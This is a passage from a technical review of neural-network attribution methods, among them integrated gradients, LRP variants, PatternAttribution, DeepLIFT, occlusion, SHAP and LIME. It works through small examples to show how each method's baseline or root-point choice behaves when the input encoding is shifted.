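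Another of their theorems drops the restriction to path methods and replaces symmetry preservation with several axioms, including proportionality, which does refer to zero. It requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution from a zero baseline is proportional to its value. The axiom comes from cost sharing, where the features might be the dollars that several people invested in a project. Zero then means that a person invested nothing, and there would be no reason to move it. A pixel value of zero has no such fixed meaning, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks less natural for machine learning.

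### Three requirements that compare different things

In these theorems, an attribution method takes a model, an input and a baseline, all supplied by the user. The shift test compares A(f1, x) with A(f2, x + m), where the baseline is not an argument, so A has to include a rule for choosing one. Integrated gradients can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and affine scale invariance and still fail the shift test with a zero baseline.

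| Requirement | First explanation | Second explanation | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation invariance | f1 at (1, 0), baseline (0, 0) | ½ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) at (1, 0), baseline (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Affine scale invariance | f1 at (1, 0), baseline (0, 0) | f2 at (0, −1), baseline (−1, −1) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Input invariance with a zero baseline | f1 at (1, 0), baseline (0, 0) | f2 at (0, −1), baseline (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |

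The second network in the first row is f1 written differently, whereas f2 is a different function.

Raw gradients show the opposite pattern, so neither requirement implies the other. They pass the shift test but fail affine scale invariance, because a gradient depends on the size of the unit. In the electricity example, the gradient is 2 per degree Celsius and about 1.1 per degree Fahrenheit.

### The baseline that comes with the software

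Most users run integrated gradients through a library, giving it a network and an image but no baseline. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a guide to the method in a PyTorch library, gives zero as the default for a missing baseline. DEEL-AI's *integrated gradients*, from the documentation of another library, also lists a default of 0.0.

Someone who runs Captum's default on the MNIST perceptron in both codes is performing the shift test with a zero baseline, and will get two different maps. Tan's remedy would fix this, but only for someone who knows that there are two codes and how much they differ. A user normally has one network and one code, and so has no second code to adjust the baseline for. The best reply to the fairness objection is that people use the method together with its default, so the test should evaluate them together. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* similarly treats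 the reference as a hyperparameter, a setting that the method itself does not determine, and reports separate results for each choice.

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that users need to choose the baseline carefully, and lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices for image classification. However, the software still runs if the user doesn't specify a baseline.

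The same default affects explanations of hidden neurons. Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes two methods, layer conductance and internal influence, that score the neurons of a chosen layer and also use a zero baseline by default. Both methods integrate along a path from an input baseline, and zero stands for a different picture in each network, so the scores can differ even though the values inside f1 and f2 match for corresponding pictures. The two-feature network has only one neuron, so its conductance is the whole change in output from the baseline, which is 2 in f1 and 1 in f2. Captum's gradient times activation method for layers needs no baseline, and it gives both networks the same scores for a hidden layer.

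A baseline that moves with the data can still be a bad choice. The documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, describes a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows day or night. With a black baseline, dark pixels get zero attribution, although the classifier probably relies on darkness to recognize night. A uniform shift would not reveal this problem, because the black baseline would shift with the data and the dark pixels would get zero attribution both before and after the shift.

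### Letting the network choose

Tan looks for a baseline that is uninformative to the network. A black image may look empty to a person, but it is strong evidence to a classifier that separates black pictures from white ones. Tan therefore proposes the maximum entropy baseline, an input for which the network is least certain of the class. With ten classes, entropy is highest when each class has a probability of 10%.

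Tan first tried this on small artificial datasets in which only some features determined the label. Among baselines with the same value in every feature, those near the entropy peak gave maps closest to the known answer. MNIST has no known answer, so Tan compared the maps for 100 test images per network with a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods. The best baselines were again close to the entropy peak for two of the networks, and moved towards it for two others whose peaks were far from zero.

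Tan made one of those last two by shifting the data and compensating in the first layer. The best baseline moved in the direction of the shift instead of staying at zero. We would expect this if a good baseline is a particular image rather than a particular pixel value. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 17 voting methods include gradient times input, which fails the shift test. The vote itself may therefore have changed with the encoding.

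Tan's scores for the baselines, where higher is better, are mixed:

| Network and data | Zero | Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | Maximum entropy, unrestricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.272 | 0.277 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.531 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.445 |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise did slightly better than any of these, with 0.451. The scoring also favours Tan's proposal, because the replacement pixels come from the maximum entropy baseline, which is the baseline being tested.

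The maximum may also not be unique. Ten equal probabilities require ten equal class scores, which gives nine equations in 784 pixel values. If one input satisfies them, many others usually do too, and using different ones as the baseline can give different saliency maps.

### Four baselines for one climate prediction

A network that predicts a quantity has no class probabilities, and so no point of maximum entropy. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that the scientist should then choose the baseline that fits the question. Their network takes a map of one year's surface air temperatures, with 10,512 grid points, and estimates the global mean temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, which requires ignoring natural fluctuations such as El Niño. They trained it on 70 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 and tested it on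 10 more, with an average error of about 0.07 °C.

For the 2022 map from one of the simulations, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this one prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output at the baseline | Difference to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C |
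| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C |

With the zero baseline, the attribution fell mainly on the broad band between 55° south and 55° north, where the planet stores most of its heat. This explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, which is of little use to most climate scientists. With the 1850–1880 baseline, regions including the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean stood out, and the attribution to much of the deep tropics faded. The 2025 baseline contained a strong El Niño pattern in the Pacific, but the map did not highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations.

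Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing two methods that use different baselines, since a reader could mistake the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between the methods. This is a practical case of the fairness objection. They also observe that methods often set a baseline without the user knowing, and that geoscience papers typically do not discuss it.

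In their example, the shift test would catch a problem with the zero baseline. Climate data often come in kelvin, which is Celsius plus 273.15. The network is fully connected, so new first-layer biases could offset that shift exactly and leave every prediction unchanged. A zero baseline would then mean absolute zero, −273.15 °C, at every point on Earth, which is far outside the training data. The attributions would have to account for the difference between 15.4 °C and the network's output for that baseline. The 1850–1880 average baseline would be converted to kelvin along with the data, so its attribution map would not change.

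In standardised climate anomalies, by contrast, zero represents the climatology (the long-term average for each place), as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out. Describing the baseline as "the long-term average" rather than "zero" lets a colleague whose data are coded differently know which values to use.

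## Layer-wise propagation rules and their root points

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network, like backpropagation, but passes down a score instead of a gradient. LRP divides the class score at the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons one layer below, and continues until it reaches the pixels.

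### Passing the score down

Suppose an output neuron adds up the outputs of two hidden neurons, which are 2 and 1. The class score is 3, and LRP gives the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and 1. When the weights differ, the simplest rule, called the z-rule, divides a neuron's relevance R in proportion to what each input adds to its weighted sum:

Rᵢ = R · wᵢxᵢ / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

A neuron that feeds several others receives a portion of each one's relevance, and these portions add up. A neuron whose ReLU is off passes nothing down.

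LRP is a family of rules, and users often apply different ones at different layers. In the hidden layers, each rule uses the outputs of hidden neurons and the weights and biases above the first layer. These are all the same for f1 at x and f2 at x + m, so the relevance that reaches each first-layer neuron is the same too. Only the rule that divides this relevance among the pixels can make the two maps differ. The two-feature network has just one neuron, and its relevance is 3 in both encodings.

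### Finding a root

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) proposes a principle behind the rules, which Bach and colleagues had chosen largely by trial and judgement. Deep Taylor Decomposition gives each neuron a root point, a nearby input at which its pre-activation is zero, and approximates the neuron's relevance with a linear function around that point. Each feature's attribution is the difference between its value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope for that feature.

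A neuron with many inputs has many root points, so the method needs a way to pick one. One way is to start at the input x and move along a fixed direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. The root point is x0 = x − tv for some number t. Setting w·x0 + b to zero gives

t = (w·x + b) / (w·v),

and the attribution of feature i becomes

Rᵢ = R · wᵢvᵢ / (w·v).

The length of v cancels, so only its direction matters. The shift doesn't change w or R, so an input rule passes the shift test if every first-layer neuron has the same search direction before and after the shift.

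The common rules differ only in v. For the two-feature network and the shift of (−1, −1), they give these attributions:

| Input rule | Search direction v | f1 at (1, 0) | f2 at (0, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z-rule, bias left out | x | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| z-rule, bias counted | x, with the bias as an extra input | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| z-plus rule | x, with zeros where the weight is negative | (3, 0) | Undefined |
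| w-squared rule | w | (2.4, 0.6) | (2.4, 0.6) |
| z-B rule, bounds move with the data | x minus a corner of the allowed range | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| z-B rule, bounds stay at 0 and 1 | x minus a corner of the allowed range | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests only the z-rule and PatternAttribution, which has its own search direction. The conclusions about the other rules follow from the formula.

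### The z-rule and the missing bias

The z-rule searches for a root point along the line from the input towards zero. In f1, the terms wᵢxᵢ are 2 and 0, so the first feature gets the whole relevance of 3. In f2, the terms are 0 and 1, so the second feature gets all the relevance.

The other version of the rule treats the bias as an additional input fixed at 1 and assigns it a share of the relevance. The denominator is then the full pre-activation of 3, so the features receive (2, 0) in f1 and (0, 1) in f2, while the bias receives 1 in f1 and 2 in f2. When biases are included this way at every layer of a ReLU network, the z-rule reduces to gradient times input. The version without the bias is complete, but it also fails the test, and its two maps differ by even more.

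Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the product wᵢxᵢ in a linear model as an expansion around the reference point zero. They require attributions to add up only approximately to the output, because a bias may be impossible to assign to any feature. The shift paper similarly describes LRP as Deep Taylor Decomposition with an all-zero root point. That description is exact only if the bias is zero or counts as an input. In f1, the pre-activation at (0, 0) is 1, so zero is not a root. The version without the bias actually uses (−0.5, 0), where the pre-activation is −1 + 1 = 0.

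In the MNIST experiments, the z-rule gave different heatmaps for the original and compensated networks. It also failed under the checkerboard and cat shifts.

Two other LRP rules also fail the shift test. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) analyses LRP-β, which treats positive and negative terms wᵢxᵢ separately, and LRP-γ, which gives the positive terms extra weight. With β = 0, LRP-β keeps only the positive terms and gives (3, 0) for the first network and (0, 3) for the second. LRP-γ gives the same pair for any γ, because each network has only one nonzero term. Binder and colleagues prove that the possible range of LRP-β attributions doesn't depend on the size of the weights. This stability is useful, but it is different from the invariance that the shift test measures.

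The z-rule's result also depends on where the engineer puts the compensation. A shift of (1, 1) changes the input (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the compensated network is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). Without a bias share, the z-rule gives (4, −1). If the engineer instead adds a first layer that subtracts (1, 1) and leaves f1 as it was, LRP gives (3, 0) at the output of the added layer, as before the shift. Each neuron in that layer has a single nonzero input, which receives all of the neuron's relevance, so the final map is also (3, 0). The rule passes with one version of f2 and fails with the other, although both compute the same function.

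This can happen in ordinary use. Binder and colleagues assume that the user has merged each batch normalisation layer into the layer after it, which leaves the predictions unchanged. If a network begins by normalising its input, merging moves the mean subtraction into the biases, and the z-rule then multiplies by raw pixel values again.

### When inputs cannot be negative

Montavon and colleagues derived the z-plus rule for inputs that are never negative. They search for the root point in the direction of an input in which every feature with a positive weight is zero. The resulting rule divides the relevance in proportion to xᵢwᵢ⁺, where wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

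The rule suits hidden layers because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. At the pixels, its result depends on the encoding. In f1, the terms are 2 and 0, which gives (3, 0). In f2, the only feature with a positive weight has the value 0, so both terms are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Software that adds a small number to the denominator would return (0, 0), losing the score of 3.

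On a whole MNIST image coded from −1 to 0, the denominator would rarely be zero, because the many background pixels are −1. The numerators and the denominator would both be negative, so their ratios would be positive and the map could look normal. But it would give relevance to the background and none to the fully white parts of the digit, an error that is harder to notice than a division by zero.

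For non-negative inputs, z-plus agrees with LRP-β at β = 0. The rules differ for negative inputs because LRP-β uses the sign of the product wᵢxᵢ, whereas z-plus uses only the sign of the weight. In f2, the second feature's product is (−1)(−1) = 1, so LRP-β returns (0, 3) where z-plus fails.

### Rules that pass

The w-squared rule moves from the input along the neuron's own weights, which is the shortest way to a root. Its shares are

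wᵢ² / (w₁² + w₂² + …).

The squared weights are 4 and 1, so the features receive four fifths and one fifth of 3, or (2.4, 0.6), in both networks. The root point is (−0.2, 0.6) for f1 and (−1.2, −0.4) for f2, which is the first point moved by the input shift.

The rule contains no pixel values, so it passes the constant-shift test for every shift. For the same reason, each first-layer neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every picture, regardless of whether its pixels are black or white. The maps still differ between pictures because the neurons' relevances differ.

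Montavon and colleagues saw the effect of this in a network they trained to detect an MNIST digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The w-squared rule put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but its maps were blurred and not perfectly aligned with the strokes. A rule that accounted for the permitted pixel values also produced blurred maps, but they aligned well with the strokes.

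That was the z-B rule, for inputs with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ for each pixel. It searches towards the corner of the permitted range where the neuron's pre-activation is lowest, with lᵢ for features with positive weights and hᵢ for those with negative weights. Its shares are proportional to

xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻,

where wᵢ⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise.

In f1 both features run from 0 to 1, so the corner is (0, 1). The terms are 2 and 1, so the attribution is (2, 1). The second feature's attribution is positive because its value is 0, and raising it to 1 would have lowered the output. After the shift, the features run from −1 to 0 and the corner is (−1, 0), but the attribution is still (2, 1).

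If the user leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, the terms for f2 become 0 and 2, and the attribution is (0, 3). Montavon and colleagues coded their pixels from −0.5 to 1.5 and set l and h to those values.

When a shift differs between pixels, the z-B rule needs separate bounds for each pixel to give the same result. Consider the input (1, 1), where f1 outputs 2 and the z-B rule gives (2, 0). A shift of (1, 0) changes the input to (2, 1). With bounds of 1 to 2 for the first feature and 0 to 1 for the second, the result is still (2, 0). With a single range of 0 to 2 for both features, it becomes (1.6, 0.4). An uneven shift affects the black baseline of integrated gradients in the same way.

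Montavon and colleagues also assume that no bias is positive and that zero lies within the bounds, which guarantees that a root exists in the permitted range. They kept their biases at or below zero during training to meet the first condition. The shift can break both conditions. Subtracting w·m can make a negative bias positive, and a shift of 0.5 moves pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0.5 to 1.5, which excludes zero.

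This is not a problem for the z-B rule, because the corner moves with the data and the neuron's pre-activation there stays the same. If that pre-activation was zero or negative before the shift, a root still exists between the corner and the input. The two-feature network has a positive bias in both encodings, but its pre-activation at the corner is zero in each.

### What software offers at the first layer

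The LRP toolkits leave much of this choice to the user. For example, the documentation for iNNvestigate, a library of explanation methods, lists a group of LRP variants alongside ordinary and "bounded" versions of Deep Taylor Decomposition (copy hosted on Ecosyste.ms). The bounded version is the better choice for explaining pixels, with the bounds set to the range of the data as encoded.

The example code in TU Berlin's LRP tutorial uses a general formula with different settings for each layer. It increases the positive weights in layer 1, adds a stabilising term to the denominator in layer 2, and does neither in layer 3. The entry for layer 0 is empty, which indicates that the formula is not for the input layer. The formula includes the bias in its denominator, so applying it to the pixels would give the same (2, 0) and (0, 1) as the z-rule with the bias counted.

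### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution uses a direction learned from data. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues separate a neuron's input into a signal, which varies with the neuron's output, and a distractor, which does not. In their view, the z-rule treats the whole input as signal. The distractor cancels when the network sums the weighted inputs, but it remains in the individual products wᵢxᵢ and makes the heatmap noisy.

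A constant shift is an extreme case of a distractor because it is the same for every picture and so carries no information about the output. The same paper had already made a similar point in its linear example, where the mean of the noise hardly matters because a change of bias can compensate for it.

The pattern a of a neuron describes how its inputs vary with its output. PatternAttribution's root point is

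x0 = x − a(w·x),

with a scaled so that w·a = 1. The weighted sum at x0 is then w·x − (w·a)(w·x) = 0. The distance from the root point to the input is a(w·x). Dividing by w·x, as Deep Taylor Decomposition does, removes the input from the formula and leaves

Rᵢ = R · wᵢaᵢ.

The map therefore passes the shift test if the pattern stays the same. The pattern stays the same for a linear neuron because it comes from a covariance, which a constant shift does not change.

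For example, in the three-input dataset from the discussion of PatternNet, (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), the covariances of the two features with the pre-activation are 2/3 and −4/3. Dividing them by the pre-activation's variance, 8/3, gives the pattern (¼, −½). Multiplying the pattern by the weights gives shares of ½ and ½, so the attribution is (1.5, 1.5) in both encodings.

The root point is (½, 1) for f1 and (−¼, −½) for f2, whereas shifting the first point by m would give (−½, 0). The root point does not move exactly with the data because w·x leaves out the bias, which changes to compensate for the shift. Using the full pre-activation instead of w·x would make the root point move by exactly m but would not change the attribution.

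The shift paper gives the covariance as the reason why PatternAttribution, alone among the attribution methods, passed under the uniform, checkerboard and cat shifts.

### The printed estimator for ReLU neurons

That explanation is correct for the linear pattern. For neurons followed by a ReLU, both papers print an estimator that is not quite a covariance. As the section on PatternNet derived, replacing x with x + m adds

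m(E₊[y] − E[y])

to its numerator, where E₊ is an average over the inputs that activate the neuron and E is an average over all inputs. The difference is positive for any neuron that is active for some inputs and inactive for others.

The extra term comes from the way Kindermans and colleagues split the covariance. Let π be the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron, and let E₋ be the average over the rest. They write

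cov[x, y] = π(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y]).

The shift adds πm(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the first part and (1 − π)m(E₋[y] − E[y]) to the second. These terms cancel because the group averages, weighted by their fractions, add up to the overall average. The whole covariance is therefore invariant, but neither part is. The estimator uses only the first part to calculate the pattern for active inputs.

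In the three-input dataset, two inputs activate the neuron. The shift of (−1, −1) adds (−2/3, −2/3) to the first part and (2/3, 2/3) to the second. The pattern for active inputs changes from (½, 0) to (0, −1), as it did for PatternNet, so PatternAttribution's result changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The method fails in this example, as the z-rule does, when patterns are re-estimated from the shifted data.

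This is derived from the printed formula, and nobody appears to have reported testing it experimentally. Published code does follow the formula. TimeXAIgroup's *Source code for signxai.tf_signxai.methods_impl.innvestigate.tools.pattern* includes a copy of iNNvestigate's program for estimating patterns. For its positive ReLU pattern, the program averages x and xy over the active inputs but averages y over all inputs. It leaves out the bias when it calculates y, which makes no difference because a constant added to y cancels in E₊[y] − E[y].

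Several things could reconcile the derivation with the identical heatmaps in the shift paper:

- The group may have reused f1's patterns for f2, which would also explain the PatternNet result. In the examples in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), the program loads stored patterns along with the network.
- The group may have centred the data before estimating the patterns. Subtracting the mean of each pixel removes m, and the extra term with it.
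- The group may have used the linear estimator, which is also the default in the program that TimeXAIgroup hosts.
- Their code may have differed from the formula, for example by using E₊[y] in place of E[y], which removes the extra term.

Reuse seems most likely, because the linear estimator would have been an odd choice for a network whose layers are all dense. Kindermans and colleagues had found that this estimator worked well in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, but that in the dense layers the distractor it estimated was still considerably correlated with the output.

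They had also compared the estimators by covering an image with patches of average colour, starting with the 9 by 9 pixel patches that had the highest scores in each heatmap. A better heatmap should make the classifier's confidence fall faster. The ReLU estimator did best by a large margin, and the linear one did quite poorly. Switching to the linear estimator to re-estimate patterns after a shift would therefore probably reduce quality. Centring the data first is the easier remedy.

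### DeepLIFT

PatternAttribution, like the LRP rules, gives no relevance to the inputs of a neuron that is off. This is a problem when the neuron matters because it has switched off. Take the network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Its hidden neuron is off at (1, 1), so PatternAttribution and the gradient both give an attribution of (0, 0) there. The shift test can't reveal this because the neuron is off in both encodings.

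*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposed DeepLIFT to deal with such cases. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and compares each neuron's values in the two runs. It then works backwards using multipliers, which resemble gradients but describe the whole change from the baseline instead of a very small change.

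In DeepLIFT, the multiplier for each input to a weighted sum is its weight. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its pre-activation. DeepLIFT multiplies these multipliers along each path through the network, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's difference from the baseline.

With the baseline (0, 0), the calculation for the network above is short:

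1. The hidden neuron's pre-activation goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at (1, 1), a change of −2.
2. Its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the multiplier at the ReLU is ½.
3. Each feature has a weight of −1 into the hidden neuron, and that neuron has a weight of −1 into the output. The multiplier of each feature is (−1) · ½ · (−1) = ½.

Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so the attribution is (½, ½), which adds up to the output's rise of 1.

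DeepLIFT passes the shift test for every constant shift m if the baseline also moves by m. The compensated network then has the same hidden values at the shifted input and baseline as the original network has at the unshifted ones. The difference between the input and the baseline, the changes from baseline in every unit, and the multipliers all stay the same.

If the baseline stays at zero, DeepLIFT can fail completely. A shift of (−1, −1) moves the input (1, 1) to (0, 0), which equals the baseline, so all the differences are zero and DeepLIFT returns (0, 0) although the network still outputs 1. In the two-feature network, a fixed zero baseline gives (2, 0) before the shift and (0, 1) after it, as with integrated gradients. For a single neuron, the Rescale multiplier equals the average gradient along the straight path.

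Captum uses zero if the user supplies no baseline for DeepLIFT. It can also return the multipliers without multiplying them by the difference from the baseline, but this does not solve the problem. In the saturated network, the multipliers are (½, ½) before the shift. After the shift, with the baseline still at zero, the hidden neuron's values are the same for the input and the baseline, so Captum uses the gradient instead and returns (0, 0).

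Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero baseline for MNIST because zero was the background. By the same reasoning, images that run from −1 to 0 need a baseline of −1 at every pixel, and that baseline passes the constant-shift test. For DNA sequences, they used either the expected frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Frequencies recalculated from the shifted data would move with it and pass. Shuffled copies would also pass if the shift depended only on the letter, not its position, and both runs used the same shuffle.

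*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline as equivalent to gradient times input and simple LRP when the activation function is zero at zero. For ReLU networks, this also requires that there be no biases. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 11 it outputs 1, and DeepLIFT attributes 1 to the input, while gradient times input attributes 11. Compensating for an input shift generally adds biases to a network that had none, so the equivalence may hold for f1 but fail for f2.

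If a network computes the smaller of two positive inputs and the baseline is zero, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. To address this, Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. It uses the same differences and baseline values as the Rescale rule, so it also passes the constant-shift test when the baseline shifts with the data.

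## Occlusion and Shapley values

Some saliency methods run the model on inputs with some features removed and compare the outputs. They need no gradients, so they also work for decision trees and other models without a useful gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* did not test any of them. We can derive how these methods behave under a constant shift from the identity f2(y) = f1(y − m), but these derivations are not experimental findings.

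*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods of this kind and describes each by how it removes features, what it measures about the model (such as its prediction or error) and how it turns the measurements into scores. For most of these methods, only the way they remove features affects whether the shift changes their scores. If both networks return the same outputs for every altered input, the scores are the same too.

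### Replacing one feature at a time

Occlusion replaces a feature with a fixed value and records how far the output drops. On images it usually covers a small patch at a time. Covert and colleagues list zero as its replacement value. In the two-feature example, the results are:

| Network and input | Replacement | Output without the first feature | Output without the second feature | Attribution |
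| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 at (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 | (2, 0) |
| f2 at (0, −1) | 0 | 3 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| f2 at (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | (2, 0) |

Each attribution is the full output, 3, minus the output without that feature. After the shift, the first feature already equals 0, so replacing it with 0 changes nothing.

If r replaces feature i in the shifted input, f2 gives the same output as f1 does when r − mᵢ replaces that feature in the original input. A zero patch on an MNIST digit is therefore black in one encoding and white in the other. Occlusion passes the test for every constant shift if each pixel's replacement value is shifted by that pixel's entry of m.

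RISE also uses zeros. It sets random parts of the image to zero and scores each pixel by averaging the output over the masks that leave it visible. With all four masks of the two-feature input weighted equally, it gives (3, 2) for f1 and (2.5, 3) for f2, so the shift reverses the order of the features. FIDO-CA instead fills the hidden parts using a generative model, and it can pass the test if that model is adapted so that its fillings shift by m.

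### Every combination of features

Occlusion can miss features that substitute for each other. The saturated network from the DeepLIFT example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), outputs 1 at (1, 1). Setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives the attributions (0, 0). Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every subset of the features, called a coalition. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

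φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that lacks feature i. This is the average change in output when feature i joins, if the features join one at a time in random order.

A model normally needs a value for every feature, including the absent ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define Baseline Shapley, which takes the missing values from a baseline x0. The value of a coalition is then

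v(S) = f(features in S from x, the others from x0).

With two features, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write the first feature's score as the average of two differences:

φ₁ = ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(x0₁, x₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x0₂) − f(x0₁, x0₂)].

If f2 receives the input x + m and the baseline x0 + m, every mixture of the two equals the corresponding original mixture plus m, because each feature includes its own entry of m whether it comes from the input or the baseline. The compensated network f2 is defined so that it gives this mixture the same output that f1 gave the original one. All 2ⁿ coalition values are therefore unchanged, and so are the Shapley values. The argument holds for both uniform and non-uniform shifts, and it agrees with Sundararajan and Najmi's result that Baseline Shapley satisfies affine scale invariance.

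In the saturated network, with a baseline of (0, 0), the empty coalition has value 0 and the other three have value 1, so each feature's Shapley value is ½. As with DeepLIFT, shifting the input by (−1, −1) reduces the attribution to (0, 0) if the baseline stays at zero, and moving the baseline to (−1, −1) restores it to (½, ½).

For the usual two-feature network, Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as occlusion. They are (2, 0) before the shift. After it, they are (0, 1) if the baseline is zero and (2, 0) if the baseline moves with the data. Integrated gradients also gives these numbers. The neuron is active for every mixture involved, so the network acts as a weighted sum, and Feng and colleagues show that the two methods agree on additive models.

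### SHAP and its background data

If no single baseline is convincing, a user can average over many. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Random Baseline Shapley, and define a coalition's value as

v(S) = the average of f(features in S from x, the others from x0), with x0 drawn from a distribution D.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses this average when it treats the features as independent. In practice, D is a set of example rows called the background. According to the documentation for the SHAP library's KernelExplainer, the background can be the whole training set for a small problem, or a single row of zeros, which replaces missing features with zero.

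The three-input dataset from the PatternNet example, (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), can serve as a background:

| Background | f1 at (1, 0) | f2 at (0, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One row of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The dataset as each network receives it | (1.17, 0.5) | (1.17, 0.5) |
| The original dataset for both networks | (1.17, 0.5) | (−0.67, 1.67) |

SHAP passes when its background is the training data, because the shift adds m to every background row as well as to the input. The attributions, which are averaged over those rows, therefore do not change. SHAP fails with a background of zeros, which does not shift with the data. It also fails if someone re-encodes the data but keeps using a background file saved earlier, as in the last line of the table. This mistake is easy to make because the file contains real training data and so looks like a sensible choice.

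The R package kernelshap avoids a fixed baseline by default. According to its ModelOriented documentation, if the user supplies no background and there are enough rows to explain, the package samples the background from those rows. The documentation also allows a single row of "off" values where a natural one exists, as in MNIST. There, "off" is 0 or −1 depending on the encoding, so the row has to change with the encoding.

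For a linear model, the cancellation is visible in the formula. Lundberg and Lee give the score of feature i as

wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]),

and a shift adds mᵢ to both xᵢ and its average. They print the starting value, to which the scores are added, as the bias b. This is correct only when the weighted averages of the features add up to zero. The right starting value is the average prediction, which stays the same under the shift while b changes.

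With many features, there are too many coalitions to run them all. KernelSHAP samples some of them and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves a result that covers this approximation. If a function q changes one feature before the model f receives the input, then for a background B and the same sampled coalitions,

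KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B)).

The equation holds because changing a feature and then mixing two rows gives the same result as mixing the rows first and then changing the feature. Patel checked the equation on 12 people under two ways of grouping ages and found a difference of exactly zero. The proof extends to any q that treats each feature separately, including subtraction of m. Since f2 subtracts m from its input and then applies f1, KernelSHAP gives f2 at x + m with background B + m the same scores as f1 at x with background B.

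SHAP's original definition averages the model's output over the data points that share the known feature values, without treating features as independent. Adding m to the data does not change which points match, so this version also passes, provided that the user applies it to the shifted data. But it can credit a feature that the model ignores, and this error remains after any constant shift. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that computes y² and never uses x. In their data, almost every point has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and a very rare point has x = y = 5. Knowing either feature identifies the rare point, so the method splits the credit there equally, with about 11.25 for each feature.

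### LIME

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the input. For an image, it divides the image into regions, hides some of them at random, and fits the linear model to predict the network's output from which regions are visible. Whether the constant shift changes the explanation depends on what fills the hidden regions.

Lundberg and Lee describe a version of LIME that replaces hidden regions with the average of neighbouring pixels. A uniform shift moves that average by the same amount, so this version passes the test if both runs use the same regions and hide the same ones. A checkerboard shift can make it fail, as it does with a blurred baseline. If LIME instead fills hidden regions with a fixed colour, such as zero, it fails even under a uniform shift.

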